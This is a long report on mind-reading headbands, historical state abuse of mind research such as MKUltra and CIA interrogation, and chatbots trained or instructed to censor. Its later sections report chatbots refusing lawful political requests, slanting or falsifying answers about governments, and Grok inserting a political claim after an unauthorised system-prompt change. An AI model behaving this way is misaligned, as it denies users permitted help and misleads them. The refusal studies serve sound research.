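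Conduit, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, wants to decode what people mean before they type or say it. It plans to sell a headband for giving commands to AI assistants by thought. In December 2025 it announced that it had collected about 10,000 hours of brain recordings in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that the recordings came from thousands of people, and that Conduit believes they form the largest dataset of its kind.

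*This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026) describes a company that pays participants $50 to $55 a session to talk or type to an AI for two hours while wearing a four-pound helmet. The only requirement is that they can touch-type. The helmet combines several kinds of sensor, and the company has been vague about which. The company's model learns to predict the meaning of a person's next words from the brain activity just before them.

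Conduit's staff gave more details in an online discussion of the announcement, which frontpage reproduces. About 70% of the data came from typing and 30% from speech. Training on the typed sessions improved the decoding of speech, which suggests that the model had learned something besides finger movements. The model began to work on people outside the training data only after the dataset included more than 500 people. Predictions were 20% to 25% better for people with at least ten hours of recordings in the training data. If these results hold up, the company could decode a stranger's brain activity to some degree without a training session, which neither Tang's original decoder nor the film method could do.

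It is unclear how well the model decodes anyone's thoughts. In one published example, the person wrote that the room seemed colder, and the model produced "there was a breeze even a gentle gust". A few selected examples cannot show how often the model gets this close. WorldPing's *Inside the race to create AI telepathy*, summarising a longer report by CryptoSlate, notes that the company has not published an overall performance figure for free-form thought.

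A useful benchmark would also have to compare the model with one that had no brain data. One of the founders said the first ideas the model learned to recognise were complaints that the headset was heavy or uncomfortable. A language model given only the fact that the headset weighed four pounds might have predicted some of those complaints.

### Why a safety researcher joined

Naomi Bashkansky spent a year and a half on alignment and safety at OpenAI, then resigned on 23 July 2026 and started at Conduit the next day. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly use their thoughts to talk to AI systems. In her scenario for 2027, she glances at a graph with confusing labels, and a headband turns her vague confusion into an instruction to relabel it. By 2030, AI companies train their models to take in her encoded thoughts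 directly, including mental images that are hard to put into words. Conduit has also begun work on implants and on writing to the brain, and by 2035 AI feels to her like another limb.

Her main argument for the technology is that it would keep people involved as AI improves, so that AI adds to their abilities instead of replacing them. She also had more personal reasons. Ynet's *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* quotes her complaint that researchers at OpenAI can work only on a "narrow slice" of the problem. It also quotes her estimate that Conduit could be worth more than a trillion dollars if it became a general platform for reading from and writing to the brain.

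Her confidence that it will work rests on a trend. Conduit compares the list of numbers its model predicts, *p*, with the list that represents what the person really wrote, *q*, using their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*p* · *q*) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*q*‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. According to Bashkansky, it rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 would help as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. A Conduit employee estimated in the online discussion that a useful consumer product would need 50,000 to 70,000 hours. On this trend, going from 10,000 hours to 60,000 would bring a little over three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase. But Bashkansky does not give the height or slope of the line, so nobody can tell from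 the trend whether that gain would be enough.

She also argues that decoding does not have to be perfect. A satellite navigation system can place a car on the right street from a noisy signal because it has a map and a route. A language model can likewise fill in a noisy thought if it has information about what the person is working on.

This works well for relabelling a graph, since the user can see and correct mistakes, but it would be dangerous in an interrogation. If a suspect's file showed that he had friends in the opposition, the software might interpret an ambiguous signal as a disloyal thought, and he could not prove that he had been thinking about something else. Alegre warns in *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech* that wrong inferences from brain data can count against people, as may have happened in an Indian murder trial.

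### Loyalty tests for generals

In *Don't Build Mindreading*, one of several replies to Bashkansky's essay, Keller accepts that the technology would have benefits, having watched a grandfather lose control of his fingers, and that verified honesty could create trust. But Keller objects that mind-reading is asymmetric, because detecting disloyalty could be a matter of survival for a dictator but is of little use to friends working happily on a shared project.

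Keller's main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by lying to Nazi officials and bribing them. He could not have done this if the officials had been able to detect lies. Soldiers who privately decide not to fire on a crowd likewise rely on being able to hide their intentions. Mind-reading would also let a ruler find early doubters before they set off the kind of cascade that threshold models describe.

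Keller's essay imagines a 2030 in which generals and executives put on headbands for work each morning and occasionally take a short, routine quiz on Xi Jinping Thought. The headband measures their feelings towards the leader, and those with too much antipathy lose their jobs or worse. Nobody has to force the device on them because they already wear it to do their work. Keller doubts that a company with good intentions could prevent this, since its datasets, suppliers and former employees would help others build the same thing. The essay asks people not to fund the research, build the hardware or sell recordings of their brains.

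The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that an authoritarian government would need to scan only its security forces. Such governments can already suppress the public, he writes, and they fall when the people with weapons refuse to shoot or decide to replace the leader. Governments already use polygraphs to screen people for secret work, and Decker thinks the main protection so far has been that polygraphs do not work.

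A loyalty test would not have to be very accurate to help a regime choose officers. Suppose a regime tests 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are disloyal, and the test correctly classifies 90% of each group. It flags 90 disloyal candidates and 990 loyal ones, so about 92% of those flagged are loyal. That makes the test terrible grounds for punishment but quite a good way to choose officers, because the regime can reject everyone flagged and still have 8,920 candidates, of whom only 10 are disloyal. The disloyal share falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

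The calculation assumes that people cannot cheat and that their loyalty does not change. An officer who was sincere on the day of the test may feel differently when he faces the crowd. Regular quizzes like those Keller imagines would detect such changes better than a single screening, but they would also give officers more practice at producing the right feelings.

Decker's second fear is that a democracy with access to everyone's thoughts would punish even a passing sexual impulse. He says that British police arrest and question 12,000 people a year over offensive or annoying online messages. Such punishment seems less likely than loyalty screening, which needs no new taboo or law. He also considers the benefits small, since people can already type or dictate to an AI.

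Others thought that both critics had left out the benefits of reliable lie detection. It could free wrongly convicted people, solve old crimes, and help honest people who can't otherwise show that they are telling the truth. One reader of Decker's essay added that a dictator would have little use for it, since he has plenty of ways to coerce people without finding out the truth. That may be so for show trials, but lie detection would be useful to a ruler who fears a coup and wants to know which of his generals is plotting.

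The same reader argued that in the United States, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the Fifth Amendment's protection against forced self-incrimination already guard against forced mind-reading in many situations. These protections are strongest against the police. They are weaker for someone who agrees to a scan to get or keep a job, as happens now with polygraph screening, and they don't protect people in other countries. Some lawyers and scientists have proposed separate neurorights to fill such gaps.

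Another suggestion was to use mind-reading on the powerful, by making candidates for high office prove that they had no hidden motives. If voters could insist on this, it might be harder for a would-be dictator to gain power. But people who already hold power could refuse on grounds of national security or use a device they had adjusted themselves, and they would also write the questions. Civil servants applying for a post could not refuse the test or choose the device, so testing would probably spread more easily to lower-ranking officials than to leaders. Voters also often support politicians they already know have lied.

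Some readers doubted that a device for sending commands would catch a liar, because it might learn only the signals people produce when they concentrate on words they want to send. The Stanford experiment is some evidence against this, since its decoder picked up counting that nobody had intended to communicate. Bashkansky also hopes to decode reactions that her users have not put into words. But a decoder that detects confusion about a graph would still have to distinguish dislike of a leader from boredom, tiredness or fear of the test.

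Bashkansky replied to Keller's essay by saying that she would not comment on its substance for now, and neither she nor Conduit seems to have published a fuller answer since. The question had come up before she joined, when a commenter in the discussion of the 10,000 hours told the company that if it wanted people to remember its headset as a revolutionary computer interface, it would have to ensure that nobody used it in interrogations. Conduit's staff did not answer that comment, though they answered many others about recruitment, sensors and the weight of the helmet.

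## Cases in which states and companies used mind research on people

Around 1950, a CIA official proposed teams that would use drugs, hypnosis and the polygraph to question suspected enemy agents. The teams would also screen the agency's own staff and deal with any "loyalty cases". The National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, has published his memo in a collection of more than 1,200 records on the CIA's attempts at mind control.

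### MKUltra

The CIA began this research partly because it feared that communist governments had used drugs to obtain the false confessions their prisoners had made. It had also heard that the Soviet Union was trying to buy the world's supply of LSD. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) describes how a search for ways to protect American agents soon became a search for ways to control other people. When Richard Helms, then a senior official in covert operations, proposed MKUltra in 1953, he pointed out that the same experiments could serve both aims, giving the CIA methods it could use and showing it what an enemy might be able to do.

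MKUltra was a secret CIA fund that ran until 1964 and paid for 149 subprojects. At least six tested drugs on people without their knowledge. Eight studied hypnosis, and four studied how magicians distract an audience, which would help an agent slip something into a drink. The work involved 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, and most of the people doing it did not know that the CIA was paying. Some of it had an ordinary medical use, as when researchers looked for a knockout drug alongside painkillers for cancer patients.

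Addicts at a prison hospital in Kentucky volunteered to take hallucinogens and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. George White, a federal narcotics agent, secretly gave LSD to people he had lured to CIA apartments in New York and San Francisco. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, later put the number of tests on unwitting people at about 40. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had seen the records of cash payments, thought the number could be considerable.

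In November 1953, Gottlieb and a colleague put LSD in a bottle of liqueur at a meeting of Army and CIA scientists. One of the scientists, Frank Olson, developed symptoms of paranoia and fell to his death from a New York hotel window about a week later. The official verdict was suicide, but members of his family have questioned it.

The CIA's records conflict on whether its mind-control research worked. In a 1952 memo, its security office called a combination of drugs and hypnosis "entirely successful" on two suspected Russian double agents, one of whom later remembered nothing of the session. But the office was judging its own interrogations, and making a drugged man forget a conversation falls far short of controlling him. Around the same time, an official in charge of the research told his superior that the project's leaders had no confidence in their existing techniques and could not find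 better ones.

MKUltra did not give the CIA a reliable method of mind control. The agency's inspector general reviewed the program in 1963 and, according to the National Security Archive, reported that as of 1960 nobody knew of an effective truth serum, knockout pill or "recruitment pill", although he saw progress in using drugs to support interrogation. In 1977 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, agreed with a senator that the experiments had produced few useful results.

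An internal CIA survey from 1957 found that the agency had already used six drugs from its MKUltra programme in operations, on 33 people. At the 1977 Senate hearing, however, one official testified that he knew of no drug from the programme that had reached operational use.

John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that by the early 1960s he was satisfied that brainwashing with drugs did not exist. He and his colleagues had concluded that communist interrogators got their results by isolating prisoners and questioning them under stress for a long time. These methods are coercive but do not require any discovery about the mind.

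The secret tests stopped after a member of the inspector general's staff came across them in 1963. In 1973, Gottlieb had the MKUltra files destroyed on the orders of Helms, by then the director. A New York Times investigation in December 1974 led to official inquiries, which had little evidence to work with. In 1977, a CIA employee answering freedom of information requests found seven boxes of MKUltra's financial papers. They had survived because the budget section had sent them to storage under its own name.

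### Ewen Cameron's patients

Ewen Cameron, who directed the Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal, believed that mental illness was a set of wrong responses that a patient had learned over the years. He tried to erase them and put better ones in their place. Cooper (1986), in *Opinion of George Cooper, Q.C., Regarding Canadian Government Funding*, describes the treatment in its most developed form:

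1. Use drugs to keep the patient asleep for about ten days.
2. Continue the sleep and give electroshocks twice a day, up to 60 in all. By the end, patients might not know where they were or be able to feed themselves. Cameron called this "depatterning".
3. Play the patient a recorded message about his or her failings, for up to 16 hours a day, for about ten days.
4. Play an encouraging message for about ten days more.

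Cameron called the recordings "psychic driving". One woman heard that she had never got along with her mother, and later that she wanted people to like her. Cooper says the messages were repeated up to half a million times. Over 20 days, that would leave little more than two seconds for each repetition.

Cameron wrote that depatterning did what he intended and that fewer patients had to return to hospital. He could destroy memories, but he had no dependable way to choose what replaced them. Cooper consulted three senior medical academics and concluded that most psychiatrists would now call depatterning a failure, and an assault on the brain that was unjustifiable even by the standards of the time. Yet no doctor he spoke to would say that Cameron had gone outside acceptable practice or that his intentions were not good. Other hospitals in Montreal tolerated the treatment without adopting it.

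Alison Steel told the Canadian Press (2025) that her mother, who was probably suffering from depression, came out of the hospital childlike and unable to manage everyday tasks. Cameron said he selected mainly chronic patients whom nothing else had helped, but Hürriyet's *Bu kapıdan içeri girdiğinde çocuk denecek yaştaydı*, a Turkish retelling of a BBC report, describes a patient who does not seem to fit that description. In 1958, a judge sent Lana Ponting, then 16, to the hospital for a month because she was disobedient and kept running away from home. She remembers hearing hundreds of times that she was a good girl and a bad girl. Her medical records indicate that the staff gave her LSD and several other drugs.

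The CIA paid for part of Cameron's work, giving $84,820 through a front foundation between 1957 and 1962. Rauh and Turner, the lawyers who sued the CIA on behalf of nine of the patients, quote his application in *1957-1961, Canada*. The application proposed to break down patients' behaviour with intensive electroshock and then play them a message for 16 hours a day. Turner has said that the agency told Cameron where the money came from, but an internal CIA document states that Cameron was to remain unaware of it.

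Cooper thought it unlikely that the CIA had directed the treatment. Cameron had been using these methods before he applied for the CIA's grant, had published them openly, and had money from Canada's health department for similar research both before and after the grant. However, Cooper was advising a government that might have had to pay compensation, and he saw no patients' records and few CIA documents. If he is right, the case is a clear example of dual use, because an agency interested in breaking prisoners only had to help fund a doctor's attempts to cure people and read the results.

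Canada later set up an assistance plan for "depatterned persons", which is discussed in *Application for Authorization*, a court filing from the patients' side. In February 2025, the federal government and McGill University's hospital network asked a judge to dismiss the families' lawsuit. Ponting is one of two plaintiffs in a class action. Hürriyet reports that the Royal Victoria Hospital lost an appeal in that action, so the case can continue.

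### Learned helplessness and the CIA after 2001

The CIA's 1963 interrogation manual drew on MKUltra. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency's interrogators drew on an experiment with dogs.

In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs in harnesses. Dogs in one group could stop a shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the other group got the same shocks as a dog in the first but could not stop them. The next day, all the dogs could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Those that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, as did dogs that had not been shocked before. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop them gave up and endured the new shocks. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness, and Seligman later used the idea to explain and treat depression.

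In 2002 the CIA hired James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two psychologists who had helped train US military personnel to withstand captivity. A 2014 US Senate report found that neither had carried out a real interrogation. They had read about learned helplessness, and Mitchell had suggested that a prisoner in that state might cooperate. The methods they proposed included waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in a small box.

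The CIA first used its full set of interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah, whom it wrongly believed to be a senior leader of al-Qaeda. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times in August 2002. According to the Senate report, he became so compliant that he would lie down on the board when an interrogator snapped his fingers twice. The CIA thought he was hiding plans for attacks on the United States, but he never revealed any, and the agency eventually decided that he had not known of any.

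The experiment on dogs gave no reason to expect that the methods would make prisoners tell the truth. It made dogs stop trying to escape, and passivity is different from truthfulness. The Senate committee concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get intelligence. Of the 39 prisoners on whom the CIA was known to have used them, seven gave no intelligence, and others invented things. The CIA replied that the programme had produced valuable information, but that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it. That second point is hard to dispute without a comparison group, and it undermines any claim that the methods were necessary.

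Seligman says he had no part in this. In 2002 he gave a talk at a naval base in San Diego on how captured Americans could use his findings to resist torture, and Mitchell and Jessen were in the audience. He has said he never discussed interrogation with them and was horrified that anyone might have used his work this way. The American Psychological Association commissioned an independent review, which the lawyer David Hoffman published in 2015. Hoffman found no evidence that Seligman had knowingly helped, but thought it would have been difficult for him not to suspect why the CIA was interested. He also found that some of the association's officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep its ethics rules from restricting interrogators. Several of those officials dispute this finding.

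Mitchell denies that he was trying to make prisoners helpless in Seligman's sense, arguing that a profoundly helpless prisoner could not have answered questions. In 2016 Maier and Seligman wrote that their original theory was backwards. Passivity seems to be an animal's automatic reaction to long-lasting pain, and what the animal learns is that it has control.

Journalists uncovered much of the programme. The Senate inquiry began after the New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

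### Cambridge Analytica

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of about 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and taken psychological tests. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each page that people could like, compressed each row to 100 numbers, and fitted a statistical model to predict the person's traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It was much worse at predicting personality, where its predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 with people's test scores and so accounted for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in those scores.

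The three researchers warned that a company or government could apply the method to huge numbers of people without their consent, and that the results could threaten someone's freedom or even life. By the next year, a company was trying something similar. Aleksandr Kogan, another psychologist at the University of Cambridge, made his own personality quiz and passed data from it to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed his app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected.

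Cambridge Analytica worked on Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's presidential campaigns and boasted that it could target voters by personality. The Guardian reported in 2015 on the firm's use of Facebook users' data, but the story became a scandal only in 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, went to the press.

Regulators found a serious abuse of privacy but no evidence of mind control. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty over its handling of privacy. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common techniques, and that its own staff had worried about the gap between its marketing and what it could do. She found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum. Kogan has said that his predictions were six times as likely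 to get all five of a person's main traits wrong as to get all five right. He had an interest in playing down what he had sold, but the modest correlations in the 2013 study also suggest that such predictions had limited accuracy.

None of the regulators measured whether the advertisements changed any votes. The best-known evidence for this kind of targeting comes from cosmetics advertising. In 2017 Kosinski, Stillwell and two colleagues reported that advertisements matched to people's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. The campaign reached 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. The absolute effect was therefore small, though an effect of that size could matter in a very close election. Personalisation also added very little in the large chatbot trial of 2025.

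### India's brain-signature test

In June 2008 a court in the Indian city of Pune sentenced Aditi Sharma, a student, to life in prison for murdering her former fiancé with arsenic. Part of the evidence was a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), developed by the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan. Sharma, who said she was innocent, had agreed to take it. She sat silently in an EEG cap and listened to first-person statements about the crime, such as one about buying arsenic. The software indicated that Sharma remembered the murder, and its makers claimed that it could distinguish a person who remembered doing something from one who had only heard about it.

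A suspect whom police have questioned has heard the accusation many times and may have pictured the crime vividly. To show that BEOS did not mistake this familiarity for memory of committing the crime, its makers would have needed to test many innocent people who knew the details of a crime. No independent group had shown that BEOS could pass such a test. Tennison and Moreno describe a similar American product, "brain fingerprinting", which is based on a brain wave that occurs after someone recognises something meaningful. They warn that security agencies look for the most promising tool they can deploy, while scientists want proof first, so a tool may be used before anyone has validated it.

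Later in 2008 an official committee led by the director of India's national institute for mental health and neuroscience judged the method unscientific and recommended that investigators and courts not use it. Sharma got bail while she appealed.

The Supreme Court of India ruled in 2010, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, that forcing anyone to take a brain test, a polygraph or a "truth drug" violates the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. Police may still use these methods on someone who consents before a magistrate and has access to a lawyer. Even then, courts cannot admit the results as evidence, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. But a court may admit other evidence that police find through a voluntary test, such as a hidden weapon.

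The ruling therefore left the police with a reason to keep testing. In 2020, for example, India's Central Bureau of Investigation took four men accused of a rape and murder in Hathras to a laboratory in Gujarat for BEOS. Consent is also a weak safeguard for someone in custody, who may fear that refusing will look like guilt.

### Why a bad test can still coerce

A loyalty test that correctly classifies 90% of loyal people and 90% of disloyal people could help a regime choose officers, but most of the people it flagged would be loyal. If a million officials took it and 1% were disloyal, it would flag 9,000 disloyal people and 99,000 loyal ones. For half of those flagged to be disloyal, the test would have to clear about 99.1% of loyal people. Retesting everyone flagged would leave 8,100 disloyal people and 9,900 loyal ones if the errors were random, but they are unlikely to be. The polygraph,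 for instance, detects stress, and a loyal official who is frightened of the machine the first time will probably be more frightened the second time.

This test would be poor at identifying disloyal officials, but it might still help a government enforce obedience. Every loyal official has a one in ten chance of failing and cannot prove the machine wrong, so each has a reason to look enthusiastic and avoid anyone who might seem suspect. A minister can use a rival's failed test to remove him while ignoring his own result. An interrogator can press a prisoner to confess by telling him that the machine has already found him guilty, which works even if the machine does nothing, as long as the prisoner believes in it.

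For these purposes, a government needs a test that looks scientific, and BEOS looked scientific enough to persuade a judge. Better technology could make the threat more convincing whether or not it made the readings more accurate.

Nobody can tell from these cases how common such misuse is. The public knows many of the details of MKUltra only because someone misfiled seven boxes, and a programme without such an error might have left no trace. The failures are also poor evidence about newer tools. The CIA could not read anyone's thoughts with LSD, but it had nothing like today's decoders, which can recover the gist of a story from a cooperative listener's brain activity.

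## AI systems already trained or instructed to censor and persuade

Since 2023, China has required companies to control their chatbots' output, which is much easier than controlling a prisoner. The results are also easier to study than those of MKUltra, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and count the refusals.

### How China controls its chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, quoted by Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and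 register its algorithm before releasing the service. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration.

Chinese companies comply by intervening in the training data, in post-training and at run time. Ball and Hackemann, who compare these three points of control, cite a Financial Times report that engineers start by removing problematic material from the training data and building lists of forbidden keywords. The government also limits what engineers can use. In 2023 it blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, while the Communist Party's newspaper worked on a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text.

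Chinese companies teach their models what to refuse during post-training. China's internet regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers. Each company also needs 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

Others have tried to undo this training. The American company Perplexity retrained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, and the retrained model passed Perplexity's own fixed test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* confirmed that this model resisted censorship, but found that a compressed copy still refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Communist Party. Many people run compressed copies because these need less memory.

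Run-time filters block answers that a model's training failed to prevent. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through its API, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Users can at least see that these filters have blocked an answer.

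Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but that some officials worry strict control could hold the industry back.

The regulations are direct evidence that the government intends chatbots to censor, but they don't prove that anyone intended a particular refusal. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. It is unlikely that any official wanted chatbots to withhold that advice.

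### Measuring the censorship

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

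Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This error could be due to censorship, or it could be an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on too little text about him.

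Pan and Xu also asked the same questions in English, because Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as being trained on more Chinese text. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least, possibly because the version tested was released before the regulations took effect, but its origin in academic research might explain the low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause but that their study can't prove it.

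A later experiment avoided some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. They made three copies of each request, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, and set them in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused:

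| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models included recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or criticised the government, and whether it expressed an opinion or asked for help organising other people. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused as follows:

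| | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 24% | 54% |
| Criticising the government | 42% | 66% |

The models refused requests to help organise the government's supporters more often than requests to help criticise it. This resembles what earlier researchers found in China's censorship of social media, where officials often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. It also fits the threshold models of protest, in which people join once they see enough others joining. For non-political activities, the models refused requests that involved organising only eight percentage points more often, so organising alone did not explain the refusals.

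However, the models refused 42% of requests for mere criticism, which makes them much less selective than human censors. They could distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests, three models completed the task, and these correctly labelled political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. Developers may have forbidden more than necessary because they expected a harsher penalty for letting something through than for blocking too much. Safety training on related subjects could also have caused the extra refusals.

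Liu and colleagues argue that the extra refusals deprive the state of information, since rulers learn about corruption and failed policies from the complaints they tolerate. That loss may be small, because the company running the chatbot can still record what each user asked.

Counting refusals misses some of the ways the models restrict or slant political answers. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Some sent the user to an official agency, for example. A model can also answer fully but repeat the official line. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes does this after skipping its written reasoning, a behavior called "thought suppression" that researchers have learned to steer.

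### Official text in Western models

The American models refused 23% of requests about China, which is surprising because no Chinese regulator approves them. The Chinese government can influence these models indirectly, through the text they learn from. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* trained a classifier that was 91% accurate at recognising Chinese text that had been through censorship, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it examined.

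*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, it labelled 6.8% of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8% of OpenAI's as propaganda. In Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use, the rates were 2.4% and 1.6%, so they differed more between scripts than between models.

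*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the influence to its probable source. The researchers began with more than 700,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models.

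About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in the collection matched (1.64%), roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A developer who excluded those sites from the training data would therefore still include most of the matching documents.

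Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised the official text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that text and asked for the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

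Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

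The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

Waight and colleagues compared models' answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Models praised governments more in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, they showed little difference or were slightly more critical in the local language. A general tendency to write more kindly about one's own country would not produce this pattern alone. Fear might, because people who censor themselves also leave favourable text online, even without copying an official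 script.

Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audits on newer models. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was strongly correlated with more favourable answers (−0.89). The newer models also completed official phrases much more often than the older ones.

Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, since the articles were written for human readers. They worry that governments will now write for the models on purpose. State media are well placed to do so because their articles are often free online, while many independent newspapers charge readers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training data to 114 languages. It also examines how models' answers change when they retrieve state media articles. Propaganda could spread faster through retrieval, since an article could affect answers on the day it appears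 instead of after the next round of training.

### A protest flyer about the king of Thailand

Under Ball and Hackemann's definition, misuse either violates human rights or serves a powerful few at users' expense. China's rules clearly meet the first condition. The definition is harder to apply to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which refused to write a flyer for protests against the king of Thailand because it could not produce content that violated lèse-majesté laws, which criminalize insulting a monarch. The request came from Australia, where no such law applies.

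For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising the leaders and governments of ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones.

In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about the Thai king, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material, so companies can evidently build models that don't refuse such requests.

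The Board finds laws against criticising rulers incompatible with international human rights standards. By that standard, a model that applies Thailand's law to someone in Australia extends a human rights violation to a place the law could not otherwise reach. But the user can still write the flyer or try another chatbot, so the refusal is closer to a printer turning down a job than to a prison sentence. For a user inside Thailand, the refusal might even prevent an arrest, though only by censoring the user before the state does.

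Whether the other condition is met depends on why Gemini refused, which nobody has established. If Google trained Gemini to refuse in order to protect its business in Thailand, the refusal served a powerful company at the expense of users who could not see the reason for it. If Gemini instead picked up the habit from its training data, no one gained. Gemini's mention of the law does not show which explanation is right, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. In the Board's tests, for example, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump.

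On this evidence, the refusals have the effect of censorship but are not yet misuse, since Ball and Hackemann are concerned with people who control models deliberately. They could become misuse if a company has seen the Board's figures and leaves them in place, because it could no longer call them an accident.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to direct it to give a particular response on a political topic.

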